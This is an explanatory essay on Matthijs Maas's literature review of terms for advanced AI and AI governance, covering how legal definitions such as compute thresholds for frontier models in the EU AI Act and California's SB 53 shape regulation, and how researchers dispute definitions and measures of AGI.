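# Matthijs Maas's literature review of key concepts in advanced AI governance

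## What is the report, and why was it written?

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* is a literature review that Matthijs Maas published in October 2023 with the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group that has since become the Institute for Law & AI. Maas collected the definitions that researchers, companies and officials had given for highly capable AI and for the work of governing it. He sorted them into kinds and discussed how useful each kind would be for research or regulation. He counted 101 definitions of 69 terms for "advanced AI", his umbrella term for systems that are highly capable or could transform society, whatever their design.

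Maas objected to how loosely people used terms for advanced AI. The success of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had produced new labels ("foundation model", "generative AI", "frontier AI") that people often used interchangeably. Older terms such as "strong AI" and "artificial general intelligence" had never had settled meanings either. Some of the labels had also moved into policy. European legislators were making "general-purpose AI" a category in the EU's AI Act, and the British government had built its 2023 AI Safety Summit around "frontier AI". Maas thought that a badly chosen term could make a law ineffective, and that people should at least know how the terms differed before choosing one.

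A newcomer needs to know five of the terms from the start. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks humans can, although people dispute the exact meaning. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A foundation model is a model that developers train on broad data at large scale so that they or others can adapt it to many tasks. A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what current AI can do. *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, the UK government's discussion paper for the 2023 summit, used the term chiefly for the models under ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. AI governance means the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and also the study of them. Maas lists more than one definition for each of the five terms, so the definitions here are only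 starting points.

### Maas and the Legal Priorities Project

Maas is a legal scholar who works on international institutions for AI and on how AI affects international law. He earned his doctorate in law at the University of Copenhagen and studied the governance of extreme technological risks at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The centre's profile, *Matthijs Maas*, lists him as head of AI research at the Legal Priorities Project. He is now a senior research fellow at the same organization, which has since been renamed, and he wrote *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), according to its profile, *Dr Matthijs M. Maas*.

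Accounts of the institute's origins differ slightly. In *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, the institute traces its roots to Harvard Law School in 2019, where Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez set out to find the areas of law in which research could do the most good. The EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* page dates the idea to 2018, in an effective altruism group at the same school, and the founding to 2020. (Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and the EA Forum is its main discussion site.) The institute also looked at pandemic preparedness and institutional design before settling on AI alone.

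The Legal Priorities Project became LawAI after the report was published. On 28 November 2023 Maas was still announcing work for the Legal Priorities Project. By 7 February 2024 the staff were advertising a fellowship, in *LawAI's Summer Research Fellowship*, as "LawAI (formerly the Legal Priorities Project)", so the change became public between those dates. Copies of the report on the institute's website now carry the new name above the original date, which can mislead anyone citing it.

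### From a forum series to four reports

The project behind the report goes back at least to July 2022, when Maas began a series of posts on the EA Forum. He was concerned that people who wanted the arrival of advanced AI to go well could not agree on what to do in the near term, or even on which assumptions divided them. In *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (Maas, 2022), he proposed to set out 15 "strategic perspectives" and compare their assumptions, weak points and recommended actions. He left the fifteenth open for any perspective he had not thought of. Under the "Partisan" perspective, for example, people would pick a developer to support in the race, and under "Containing" they would coordinate with others to delay or prevent AGI.

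He also promised four appendices, the first to define the key terms and the second to review existing work in the field. The series stopped after its second post, *Components of strategic clarity*. When a reader asked in the comments whether more was coming, Maas replied that it was, though "likely in the form of a long form report" that he still had in draft.

What appeared in the autumn of 2023 was four reports, under the series title AI Foundations Reports. *Concepts* is number three.

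- Report 1 (September), which Maas wrote with José Jaime Villalobos, reviews models for international AI institutions. Maas (2024), in *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a conference talk, presented seven of them, among them a scientific panel like the one on climate change and an enforcement body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.
- Report 2 surveys 55 analogies that people have used for AI, and how such comparisons steer policy.
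- Report 4 (November), Maas (2023), *Advanced AI governance*, maps research in the field, from work on the problems through to concrete policy proposals.

The third report, *Concepts*, is probably in large part an expanded version of the promised Appendix 1. The 2022 plan for that appendix named five things to define: advanced AI, AI governance, its long-term branch, theories of impact (accounts of how an action now is supposed to produce a good outcome later) and strategic perspectives. *Concepts* covers all five, in nearly that order. It also reuses some of the wording. In 2022 Maas defined a strategic perspective as a cluster of correlated views made up of shared assumptions about the problem, a picture of what success would look like, a set of historical analogies and a set of intermediate goals. *Concepts* lists the same four elements under the name "strategic approach". Maas also kept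 his definition of the field but changed its ending. Report 4 matches the plan for Appendix 2 about as closely, and in it Maas cites the second forum post directly.

Still, this is inferred from matching text, not from a statement by Maas that the one became the other. The long report he described was also meant to continue the series, which centred on the 15 perspectives, but none of the four reports is organised around them. The appendices seem to have outgrown the report they were meant to accompany.

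### How Maas put it together

*Concepts* has three parts and three appendices. Part I gives background. Maas distinguishes three purposes for defining AI (to build it, to study its effects, and to regulate it), explains why the choice of words matters to law, and collects some criteria for a good regulatory definition. Part II is the bulk of the work, and the headline figures refer only to this part. Maas sorts the terms for advanced AI by what they refer to: the form of the system, the technical route to it, its effect on society, or particular critical capabilities. He describes the benefits and drawbacks of each group.

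In Part III Maas turns from the technology to the people who want to govern it. He covers nine terms for their tools, such as "AI strategy" and "AI policy", four for approaches within the field, and five for theories of change. The first two appendices reproduce definitions, mostly as quotations with their sources. The third has nine auxiliary terms for analysing the field, such as "key actor" and "critical moment". Someone who only wants to know what people have meant by "AGI" can go straight to Appendix 1.

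Maas says in the first of five disclaimers in his introduction that he drew on both old and new work, from academic papers, white papers, technical reports and public forums. Much of the field's vocabulary began outside journals, so a search confined to peer-reviewed papers would have missed a good deal of what people in the field say to each other. "Prosaic AGI", for example, which means AGI that developers reach without any new idea about how intelligence works, started on a blog.

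But Maas names only the kinds of source he used. He does not say where he searched, what search terms he used, what would have excluded a definition or when he stopped looking, so nobody could repeat his search. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, a later review of a narrower question, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) described their search fully enough that another team could repeat most of it and dispute the details. They searched three named databases for papers from 2012 onwards, requiring a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym, and excluded papers on single applications such as medical diagnosis. That left 896 records after they removed duplicates, of which they kept 37 studies. They also went through more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand, using stated keywords.

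"Literature review" is still a reasonable name, since the phrase covers loose surveys as well as systematic ones, and Maas does not present his as systematic. In a catalogue of meanings, wide coverage also matters more than proportion, because one clear example is enough to show that somebody uses a word in a certain way. The missing method does limit the figure of 101, which is a count of what Maas gathered and cannot show how common any definition is. If one term has many entries and another has two, the first may be more contested, or Maas may have known its literature better.

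The lack of a stated rule for what goes in also makes gaps hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues call Maas's overview comprehensive but point out that it does not define "AI model" or "AI system", although it does define the more specific "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI system". They found the same two terms missing from five other overviews. The omission matters because the EU's AI Act gives different duties to providers of models and providers of systems. Maas could fairly answer that neither phrase is a term for *advanced* AI, but a reader cannot tell whether he decided to leave them out or never considered them.

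Report 4, published a month later, explains how Maas chose its sources more fully than *Concepts* does. He lists four criteria, any one of which qualifies a work for inclusion, and says he mostly omits unpublished drafts. He also estimates his coverage, which he doesn't do in *Concepts*. He thinks he has captured "at best ~70%" of the research on many of the questions, and probably less. The number is a guess, but it gives readers some idea of how much is missing.

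### What Maas chose not to do

The other four disclaimers are about limits that Maas set for himself. In one, he says he was more interested in mapping how people talk than in policing it, so he kept terms that many experts consider vague, contested or out of date. He argues that vagueness is a reason to examine a term more closely, since people will then either make it more precise or find that it can't be fixed. An old term can also show where a newer one came from. This policy makes the list uneven. "WIDGET", short for "Wildly Intelligent Device for Generalized Expertise and Technical Skills", appears in the same appendix section as "high-risk AI system", which European legislators were then writing into law.

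Maas also warns that his review records a debate that is still changing, and that only some of the recent terms may last. The IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, has handled the same problem by revising its glossary. It started the glossary in the same autumn with 61 terms, and by *101 AI governance key terms for 2025* it had updated definitions and expanded the list to more than 100. The IAPP chooses terms that professionals regularly use, which suits a working glossary. Maas also wanted disputed and half-forgotten terms, and for those a dated record has some value because it preserves what people meant in 2023.

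The most important disclaimer is that the survey leaves out normative terms, which describe AI as somebody thinks it ought to be. Maas mentions 14 of them, including "responsible AI", "trustworthy AI", "aligned AI" and "human-centered AI". He excludes them because only some of their authors had especially advanced systems in mind. He concedes that one could extend many or all of the terms to such systems, and recommends that as future work.

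This is a reasonable way to limit the review's length, but the line between what it includes and what it leaves out is less clear than it sounds. The terms Maas does include are full of value judgments. "Rogue AI", "stable totalitarianism" and "suffering risks" all describe outcomes that the people using them want to prevent. The survey therefore has far more terms for outcomes to avoid than for outcomes to aim at. A legislator has to deal with both, and would need to look elsewhere for terms that describe goals.

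Maas declines to name a correct term because engineers, social scientists and regulators want different things from a definition, and a word that suits one group may fail another. He does not expect agreement on words to settle many problems by itself, and he would rather people understand their disagreements than hide them behind a consensus. He still judges throughout Part II which kinds of definition would hold up in regulation, and he ends by suggesting that the field may eventually have to commit to some of its terms.

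## Why does the wording of a definition matter to law?

In Part I, Maas matches each of his three purposes for defining AI terms with the kinds of definition that suit it. Researchers who want to build AI need to settle what counts as AI research, the field's goal and the steps towards it, so definitions by the system's form or the technical route to it suit them best. People who study AI's effects look from the outside at both the technology and the companies that develop and maintain it, and Maas thinks definitions by social impact or risky capability suit them better. Regulators need a term that picks out what a law will cover. In principle any kind of definition can do that, including a technical one if the rule is about a single technique, but Maas thinks that impacts and capabilities usually work better in practice. Regulators also need a more precise boundary than a lab does, because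 an inspector has to decide whether a rule about AGI applies to a particular system, while a lab can aim at AGI without knowing exactly where the boundary lies.

### How a term frames the debate

A term can influence policy before anyone drafts a law. Maas argues that even a neutral-looking definition singles out some features of the technology as important, and he cites two studies in support.

Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020), in *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, asked how much the answer to "who is ahead in AI?" depends on what counts as AI research. They compared three ways of finding AI papers among articles published since 2010: a search for more than a hundred keywords and patterns, a method from the publisher Elsevier that uses machine learning to weight keywords, and a language model trained on the subject labels that authors give their own preprints. Each method found between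 1.08 and 1.73 million articles, but all three agreed on only 18.8% of the combined total.

Murdick and colleagues then measured leadership by each region's share of the most-cited 1% of articles. By their definition, China passed the United States in 2018. The Allen Institute for AI, using another definition, had projected that this would happen in 2025. The definition explains only part of that gap, because the two groups also assigned papers to countries differently and counted citations differently, and nobody separated the effects. Murdick and colleagues' comparison between subfields is easier to interpret because they kept the method fixed and changed only the subject. China took the lead in computer vision in 2017 and in robotics in 2019, but had not taken it in language processing by the time their data ended. Whether an official saw China or the United States as the leader would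 therefore have depended on whether they thought of AI as image recognition or as language processing.

Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, compared researchers' definitions of AI with those in policy documents. They surveyed 98 AI researchers, ran a second survey of 86, and read 40 documents that governments, companies and non-profits published between 2017 and 2019. Only 18 researchers in the first survey wrote their own definition, and 72% of those definitions described a system that reasons or performs well by some stated standard, without comparing it to people. In the second survey, 65% of researchers preferred an example definition of that kind. In the policy documents, 57% of the definitions compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

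Krafft and colleagues worried that comparisons with humans would draw attention to hypothetical machines and away from systems already in use, such as automated licence plate readers, which 80% of the researchers in the first survey counted as AI. They found that the two groups used different words, but did not test whether the wording changed anyone's priorities. The worry is also out of date. In 2019, a definition based on human-like performance mostly described future systems, but since ChatGPT it describes products that people use every day.

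### How a definition sets the reach of a law

Once a term is in a statute, its definition determines what the law covers and what an agency may do about it. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) explain in *Defining "Frontier AI"* that the US Congress usually defines key terms to establish an agency's authority, and that the agency then writes more exact definitions in its regulations. A definition can limit a word's ordinary meaning, extend it or make exceptions. The definition of "general-purpose AI model" in the EU's AI Act, for instance, excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

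Courts in many jurisdictions read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which, as Maas points out, may not be what specialists mean. Dictionary definitions of "frontier", for example, don't mention training runs. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) argue in a later LawAI paper, *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, that a law aimed at frontier models would be unacceptably uncertain if it did not define them. Some companies would do more than the law required, out of caution, and others would break it by accident.

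Legislators often define AI badly. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzelt, 2025) reviewed 100 official definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would count a sundial as AI, and another third did not define AI.

While a technology is new, lawmakers do not understand it well enough to choose the right term, and by the time they do, the wrong one may be hard to remove. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma. Agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, is at the early stage now. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers on its governance and found no settled legal definition.

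Correcting a mistake has also become harder in the United States since Maas wrote. In 2024 the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from the policy programme Aspen Digital, opens by arguing that legislators must now get definitions right themselves because they can no longer leave the job to agencies. This slightly overstates the change, since Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term, though it can't rely on vague wording to have the same effect.

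### When the defining term stops tracking the goal

Maas warns of "governance misspecification", in which a legal term is a poor proxy for the goal behind it. A legislature has a goal, such as keeping powerful computers away from adversaries, and chooses a term to stand in for it. Whether the law works then depends on how well the term matches the goal, but legislators seldom state this assumption in the law. The term may be a poor proxy from the start because the drafters misunderstood the technology, or it may become one as the technology changes. Either way, the law can become inefficient, useless or harmful to its own purpose. LawAI's later article, *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, takes the name from technical AI safety research, where "specification" is the problem of defining what an AI system is for.

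In one of Maas's three historical cases, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" in the 1990s, starting with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so fast that, according to Maas, the government had to revise the threshold six times within a decade. Regular updates, the usual remedy for an outdated threshold, did not stop adversaries from getting the computing power they needed, and the controls may have harmed national security by holding back American manufacturers.

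The second case is the Outer Space Treaty of the late 1960s, which banned states from placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed a system that could send a nuclear weapon through space on only part of an orbit, so the wording did not cover it. The example is less clear-cut than Maas suggests, because Article IV of the treaty also forbids states to station such weapons in space "in any other manner". The treaty does not ban ordinary ballistic missiles either, although they pass through space on the way to their targets, so the drafters may never have meant to ban a weapon that was only passing through.

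For the third, Maas relies on the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who described how American rules from the early 2010s defined drones and self-driving cars too broadly or too narrowly. This led to inefficiency and the repeal of some rules.

Maas chose these cases because they went wrong, so we can't infer from them how often laws fail in this way. Many proxies work tolerably well. A speed limit, for example, is a crude proxy for dangerous driving, but few people want to replace it with a law against driving dangerously fast.

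### What a legal definition has to do

To judge definitions before they fail, Maas uses six requirements from Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019). Schuett drew them from EU and American law and from good drafting practice.

| A legal definition should be | What this means | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | It leaves out cases that do not need regulating, given the law's goal | Proportionality |
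| Not under-inclusive | It covers the cases that do | Effectiveness |
| Precise | People can tell clearly whether a case falls under it | Legal certainty (EU), vagueness doctrine (US) |
| Understandable | In principle, people without expert knowledge can apply it | Legal certainty (EU), vagueness doctrine (US) |
| Practicable | People can apply it with little effort and the information they usually have | Good legislative practice |
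| Flexible | It can accommodate technical progress | Good legislative practice |

The last column matters because a regulation that violates a higher-ranking principle of law can be void, while one that only ignores good practice is worse but still valid.

Schuett tested existing definitions of "AI" against the list. He found them too broad and too vague, and sometimes too narrow. He considered their understandability and practicability debatable, and only their flexibility satisfactory. Many of them cover game-playing programs that don't need regulation, but a definition that requires a system to achieve its goals would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. He concluded that lawmakers should define a law's scope by the techniques, uses or capabilities that cause the risk, rather than by the term "AI".

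Maas adds clarity in advance, a criterion that others had suggested. A developer should be able to tell whether the law will apply before releasing a model, and ideally before building it. He also warns that the criteria can conflict. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), commenting on advice to the state of California in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, also ask whether people can easily get around a definition. Schuett has no separate test for that, and the example of the Soviet weapon suggests that one would be useful.

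### The frontier model as a test case

"Frontier model" shows how the criteria conflict, because Maas found three ways of defining it and each is good at something different. Suppose that a company trains a language model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. (FLOP here means the number of arithmetic operations in training, also called training compute.)

One way to write the definition is to set a threshold for training compute. A definition that Maas quotes sets it at 10^26 FLOP, which excludes the model. Another covers everything within a factor of ten of GPT-4, or above 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which easily includes it. Under either definition, the company knows before training starts whether its model will be covered. Maas objects that compute is an unstable proxy for the dangerous capabilities that people are worried about.

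Other definitions compare a model with the best existing ones. By that standard, the hypothetical model might well have qualified in 2023, when it would have used more than twice the compute of GPT-4, but it probably would not qualify today. Maas objects that regulators would have to keep updating the threshold. The law would also stop covering a model once better ones appeared, even though the model had become no safer. By then, people might have modified it or combined it with other tools in ways the original tests did not cover.

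A definition can instead name dangerous capabilities, such as designing chemical weapons or evading human control. Maas thinks this is less likely to go out of date than a compute threshold. But a compute figure such as 5 × 10^25 doesn't show whether a model has these capabilities, so someone has to test the model. Maas objects that it remains unclear how to build tests that identify or predict these capabilities in advance.

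Lawmakers have mostly chosen definitions based on compute. The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which defined "dual-use foundation models" partly by dangerous capabilities and used compute to decide which developers had to report to the government. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same threshold in SB 53, enacted that September. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than that amount of compute, counting the developer's later fine-tuning and other modifications as well as the original training run.

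According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, other American legislators have followed California. New York's RAISE Act originally also had a minimum training cost of $100 million and covered "distilled" models, which are smaller models derived from larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both features with California's language. Illinois's SB 315 and a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, also match California's language.

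The EU uses two lower compute thresholds. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This test is indicative, and a model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, however much compute was used to train it. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The developer can rebut this presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

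| Rule | Line (FLOP) | The model at 5 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | In, unless its abilities are unusually narrow |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | In, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
| Reporting rule proposed under the 2023 US order | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Out, unless trained mainly on biological sequences |
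| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Out, unless later training more than doubles the total |

The same model is therefore presumed to pose a systemic risk in the EU but is not a frontier model in California. The EU presumption could also weaken as competitors moved ahead, because the developer could argue more convincingly that its model was no longer among the most capable. If that argument succeeded, the model would escape the EU classification for the same reason Maas gave against relative definitions.

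A compute threshold can end up covering too many models or too few. No model on the market had crossed 10^26 FLOP when the Biden administration chose that number. Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025, and Maldonado cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a category meant for a handful of systems could come to include hundreds. Developers are also learning to get the same capability from less compute. If the amount needed for a given level of capability halved, a developer could match a model just above California's line with one trained on about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the law would cover only the larger model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) raises the further problem that companies now get better results by having a model do more computation when it answers a question. In her chapter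 on SB 53 for the Aspen Digital handbook, Miranda Bogen finds it unclear whether the California definition counts that computation.

LawAI's later work is more favorable to compute thresholds than Maas was. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls them one of the best options available for identifying models that may be high-risk, and Arnold and Bernardo call them "an excellent initial filter" that regulators could combine with capability tests. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends a similar approach. Crossing the threshold would trigger notification and testing, and the results would help determine which safeguards the developer needed.

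This deals fairly well with over-inclusion, since a developer whose model turns out to be harmless has only had to report and test it. It does much less about under-inclusion, because the filter gives nobody a reason to test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Much then depends on how quickly somebody can change the threshold. The Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself through a delegated act. California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

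Even so, the choice of compute is understandable because it is precise, easy to apply and clear in advance, and neither of the other approaches offers all three. Lawmakers have accepted a measure less closely tied to the danger to get a rule that companies can follow.

### Should some laws avoid defining AI?

Nicholas Garcia, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, questions whether lawmakers need to make this choice so often. In the closing essay of the handbook by Adams and colleagues, he argues that some laws about AI should not mention it. Discrimination, unsafe products and deception are older than AI, and a law can forbid them whatever tool people use. A technical definition also risks preserving the assumptions of its time. Early American telecommunications law assumed voice calls over dedicated circuits, which made data networks hard to classify when they arrived. Garcia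 adds that when a law does define AI, other terms such as "deployer" and "consequential decision" often determine whom it covers. He thinks those terms would sometimes be enough without a definition of AI.

Other papers reach similar conclusions. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators target uses and impacts and rely on technical proxies sparingly. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, just as American law regulates companies in banking and insurance, where risky products also change quickly.

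Maas does not discuss leaving AI undefined, but he could accept much of the case for it. Garcia's telecommunications example would fit among his own cases of misspecification, and his advice to begin with the purpose of a definition allows for the answer that a particular law doesn't need one. He could also reply that dropping the word "AI" does not get rid of proxies, since someone still has to decide which decisions are "consequential". The phrase "in orbit" named a place rather than a technology, and by his account it still failed. A rule for companies also needs a way to identify which companies it covers. SB 53's strictest duties apply only to developers of frontier models with at least $500 million in revenue, so the law still needs the contested definition.

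His best reply would be that some rules have to apply before any harm occurs. A ban on discriminatory hiring can work without a definition of AI, because the wrong is the same whether a manager or a program rejects the applicant. But a government that wants developers to test models before release, in case they help someone make a weapon, has to specify in advance which models it means. Garcia accepts that definitions are sometimes unavoidable, and testing before release looks like one of those cases.

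## How does the report sort the terms for advanced AI, and what does it conclude about each kind?

Maas adapted the sorting in Part II from Schuett, who divided legal definitions of AI by whether they rely on the general term "AI", particular techniques, applications or capabilities. Maas kept four kinds but changed what they refer to.

| Kind of definition | Question it answers | Sample terms |
|---|---|---|
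| Essence-based | What sort of system is it? | AGI, superintelligence, foundation model |
| Development-based | How will people build it? | Seed AI, whole-brain emulation |
| Sociotechnical-change-based | How much will it change society? | Transformative AI, general-purpose technology |
| Risk-based | Which critical or dangerous things can it do? | APS system, prepotent AI |

The third kind is the furthest from Schuett's original. An inspector can already examine an application such as screening job candidates, but a change in society may take decades to show. Many of Maas's criticisms of the third kind follow from this difference.

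### Terms for the form of the system

Essence-based definitions describe what a system is like, for example that it has a mind, acts autonomously or performs as well as a human across many tasks. They include the oldest and best-known terms in the survey. Maas thinks it helps that they are familiar and that the public can grasp a word like "human-like" more easily than a technical one. These terms also don't tie a policy to one engineering method, and they encourage people to plan for systems that don't exist yet. He also argues that because several companies say they are trying to build AGI, the public can debate whether it wants them to, even if sceptics are right that they will probably fail.

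Maas lists more drawbacks than advantages to using familiar terms. The terms are associated with old disputes, and they go in and out of fashion. People may dismiss them as science fiction, or assume that AGI is inevitable and stop asking whether anyone should build it. They also use the terms inconsistently and disagree about how to measure them. Finally, a system can do great harm without being general, so a law that applies only once AGI exists may take effect too late.

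Maas thinks an ambiguous term can still be useful, as "environmental policy" is even though nobody has settled the boundaries of "the environment". But he expects legal duties written around "AGI" would cover too many companies or too few. From this group he prefers "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI system", because such systems already exist and neither term limits how capable they can be.

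Three of the AGI definitions in Maas's appendix differ widely. The loosest requires only that a system can pursue varied goals in varied settings. Another requires "AI that is capable of solving almost all tasks that humans can solve". The third, from OpenAI's charter, requires "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The second and third systems in this table are imaginary.

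| System | Varied goals, varied settings | Almost all human tasks | Outperforms humans at most valuable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in 2023 | Arguably yes | No | No |
| An all-rounder that matches people at nearly everything but never beats them | Yes | Yes | No |
| A worker that beats people at most paid jobs but can do little else | Yes | No | Yes |

The third system could put millions of people out of work without being AGI by the second definition. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that the first system was already AGI, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the term mixes how many things a system can do with how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do little else, while the first large language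 models could do many things, though not very well.

"Superintelligence" has similar problems. One definition that Maas quotes describes an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. Another requires more intelligence than humans "in all respects", so a system would not qualify if humans were still better in even one respect. A third requires AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI", which is no clearer than the term "AGI".

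### Are these terms still speculative?

In 2023 Maas warned that officials might put off acting on "AGI" or "superintelligence" because the words sounded far-fetched. This is much less of a problem now. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. The same month, Google DeepMind said that AGI was close and opened an institute to study what comes after it (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

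The term "superintelligence" has even entered diplomacy. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House announced a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that month. But President Trump dislikes the word "AI" and uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the American text has "SI" where the Chinese text has "AI". This doesn't support the report in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) that Trump and Xi had agreed on the new name.

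A politician can therefore say "superintelligence" without sounding like a science fiction writer, but the word used this way would also apply to a spam filter. Maas's warning about inconsistent use has held up better than his warning about speculation.

### Can anyone measure AGI?

A month after *Concepts* appeared, Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published "Levels of AGI", which rates a system's breadth and performance separately. They placed the leading language models of the time at the first level, "Emerging AGI". No public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

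In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and they give models a percentage score against that definition. Their tests cover ten areas, such as reasoning, working memory and vision, drawn from a standard theory of human intelligence. Each area is worth 10% of the score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

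The total depends heavily on the decision to add the ten scores. A system that can't form memories could still reach 90%, although a person with that disability would struggle to live alone. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), a response from the same month, combines the scores using a range of exponents, which determine how far a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, GPT-5's zero for memory would reduce its total from 57% to zero.

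Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and one of Morris's co-authors, uses "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is a lower bar than matching a well-educated adult.

So researchers can measure AGI once they have chosen a definition, but they have not agreed on one. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used five families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the family that measures task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the economic family could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose and scored the definitions. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts on particular systems are out of date, but the disagreement between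 the families does not depend on those verdicts.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that differing definitions explain much, but not all, of the disagreement over when AGI will arrive. Some forecasters date its arrival from the first system in a laboratory and others from visible effects on the economy, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major effect on jobs until 2045" could both be right. But people in the same organisation who use the same data and definition still disagree widely.

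Sarma and colleagues use the example of a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They treat these as different targets because full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. But a 2016 survey had found a similar gap, with estimates of 45 and 120 years, and Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, describe its two questions as logically equivalent. If they are right, part of the gap comes from how people react to the wording of the questions, and a better definition of AGI would not remove that part.

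### Terms for the route

Development-based definitions identify advanced AI by how people expect to build it. Maas distinguishes 11 pathways, including scaling up existing methods, imitating evolution, copying a brain in software, joining human brains to computers, and giving an AI a robot body to learn with. Terms of this kind include "seed AI", the first in a series of systems that each improve themselves, and "whole-brain emulation", software that models a brain in fine detail.

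These terms keep discussion close to what laboratories are doing, and regulators can use them to target a technique that causes a particular problem. They also affect which policies seem relevant. If advanced AI came from brain implants, the law would have to deal with consent and employers monitoring workers' brains. If it needed a new scientific idea, a small team without much computing power might build it suddenly. If it came from scaling, governments could focus on computing power.

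Terms that define advanced AI by how it is developed fail if developers take another route, so Maas recommends them mainly for technical research. The categories have already blurred. In 2023 he listed "seed AI" separately from scaling and said the term might be very obscure to mainstream researchers. Sarma and colleagues note that by February 2026 OpenAI was describing GPT-5.3-Codex, a scaled-up language model, as its first model to be "instrumental in creating itself". A law limited to one of the two routes might have missed a system that combined them.

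### Terms for the effect on society

Sociotechnical-change-based definitions classify AI by its effects on society, rather than by what a system is or how it works. Maas thinks they suit people who study those effects, because they avoid arguments about whether a particular system counts as AGI and allow comparisons with earlier technologies. But those comparisons can mislead, and the terms are little known outside academic debates. His main objection is that people may be able to recognise transformative AI only after it has spread through the economy, which is too late for many kinds of regulation.

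The appendix gives six definitions of "transformative AI". The best known, by Holden Karnofsky, refers to a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra tried to make this more exact by requiring software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if everyone who could profit from it used it. That would raise growth from about 3% a year to about 30%, and the economy would double in less than three years instead of a little over two decades.

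Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, thought people were using one word for changes of very different sizes. They proposed three levels of change, all of them practically irreversible.

| Level | What changes | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One part of society | Nuclear weapons and warfare |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
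| Radically transformative | Measures of human progress and well-being, to an extreme degree | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

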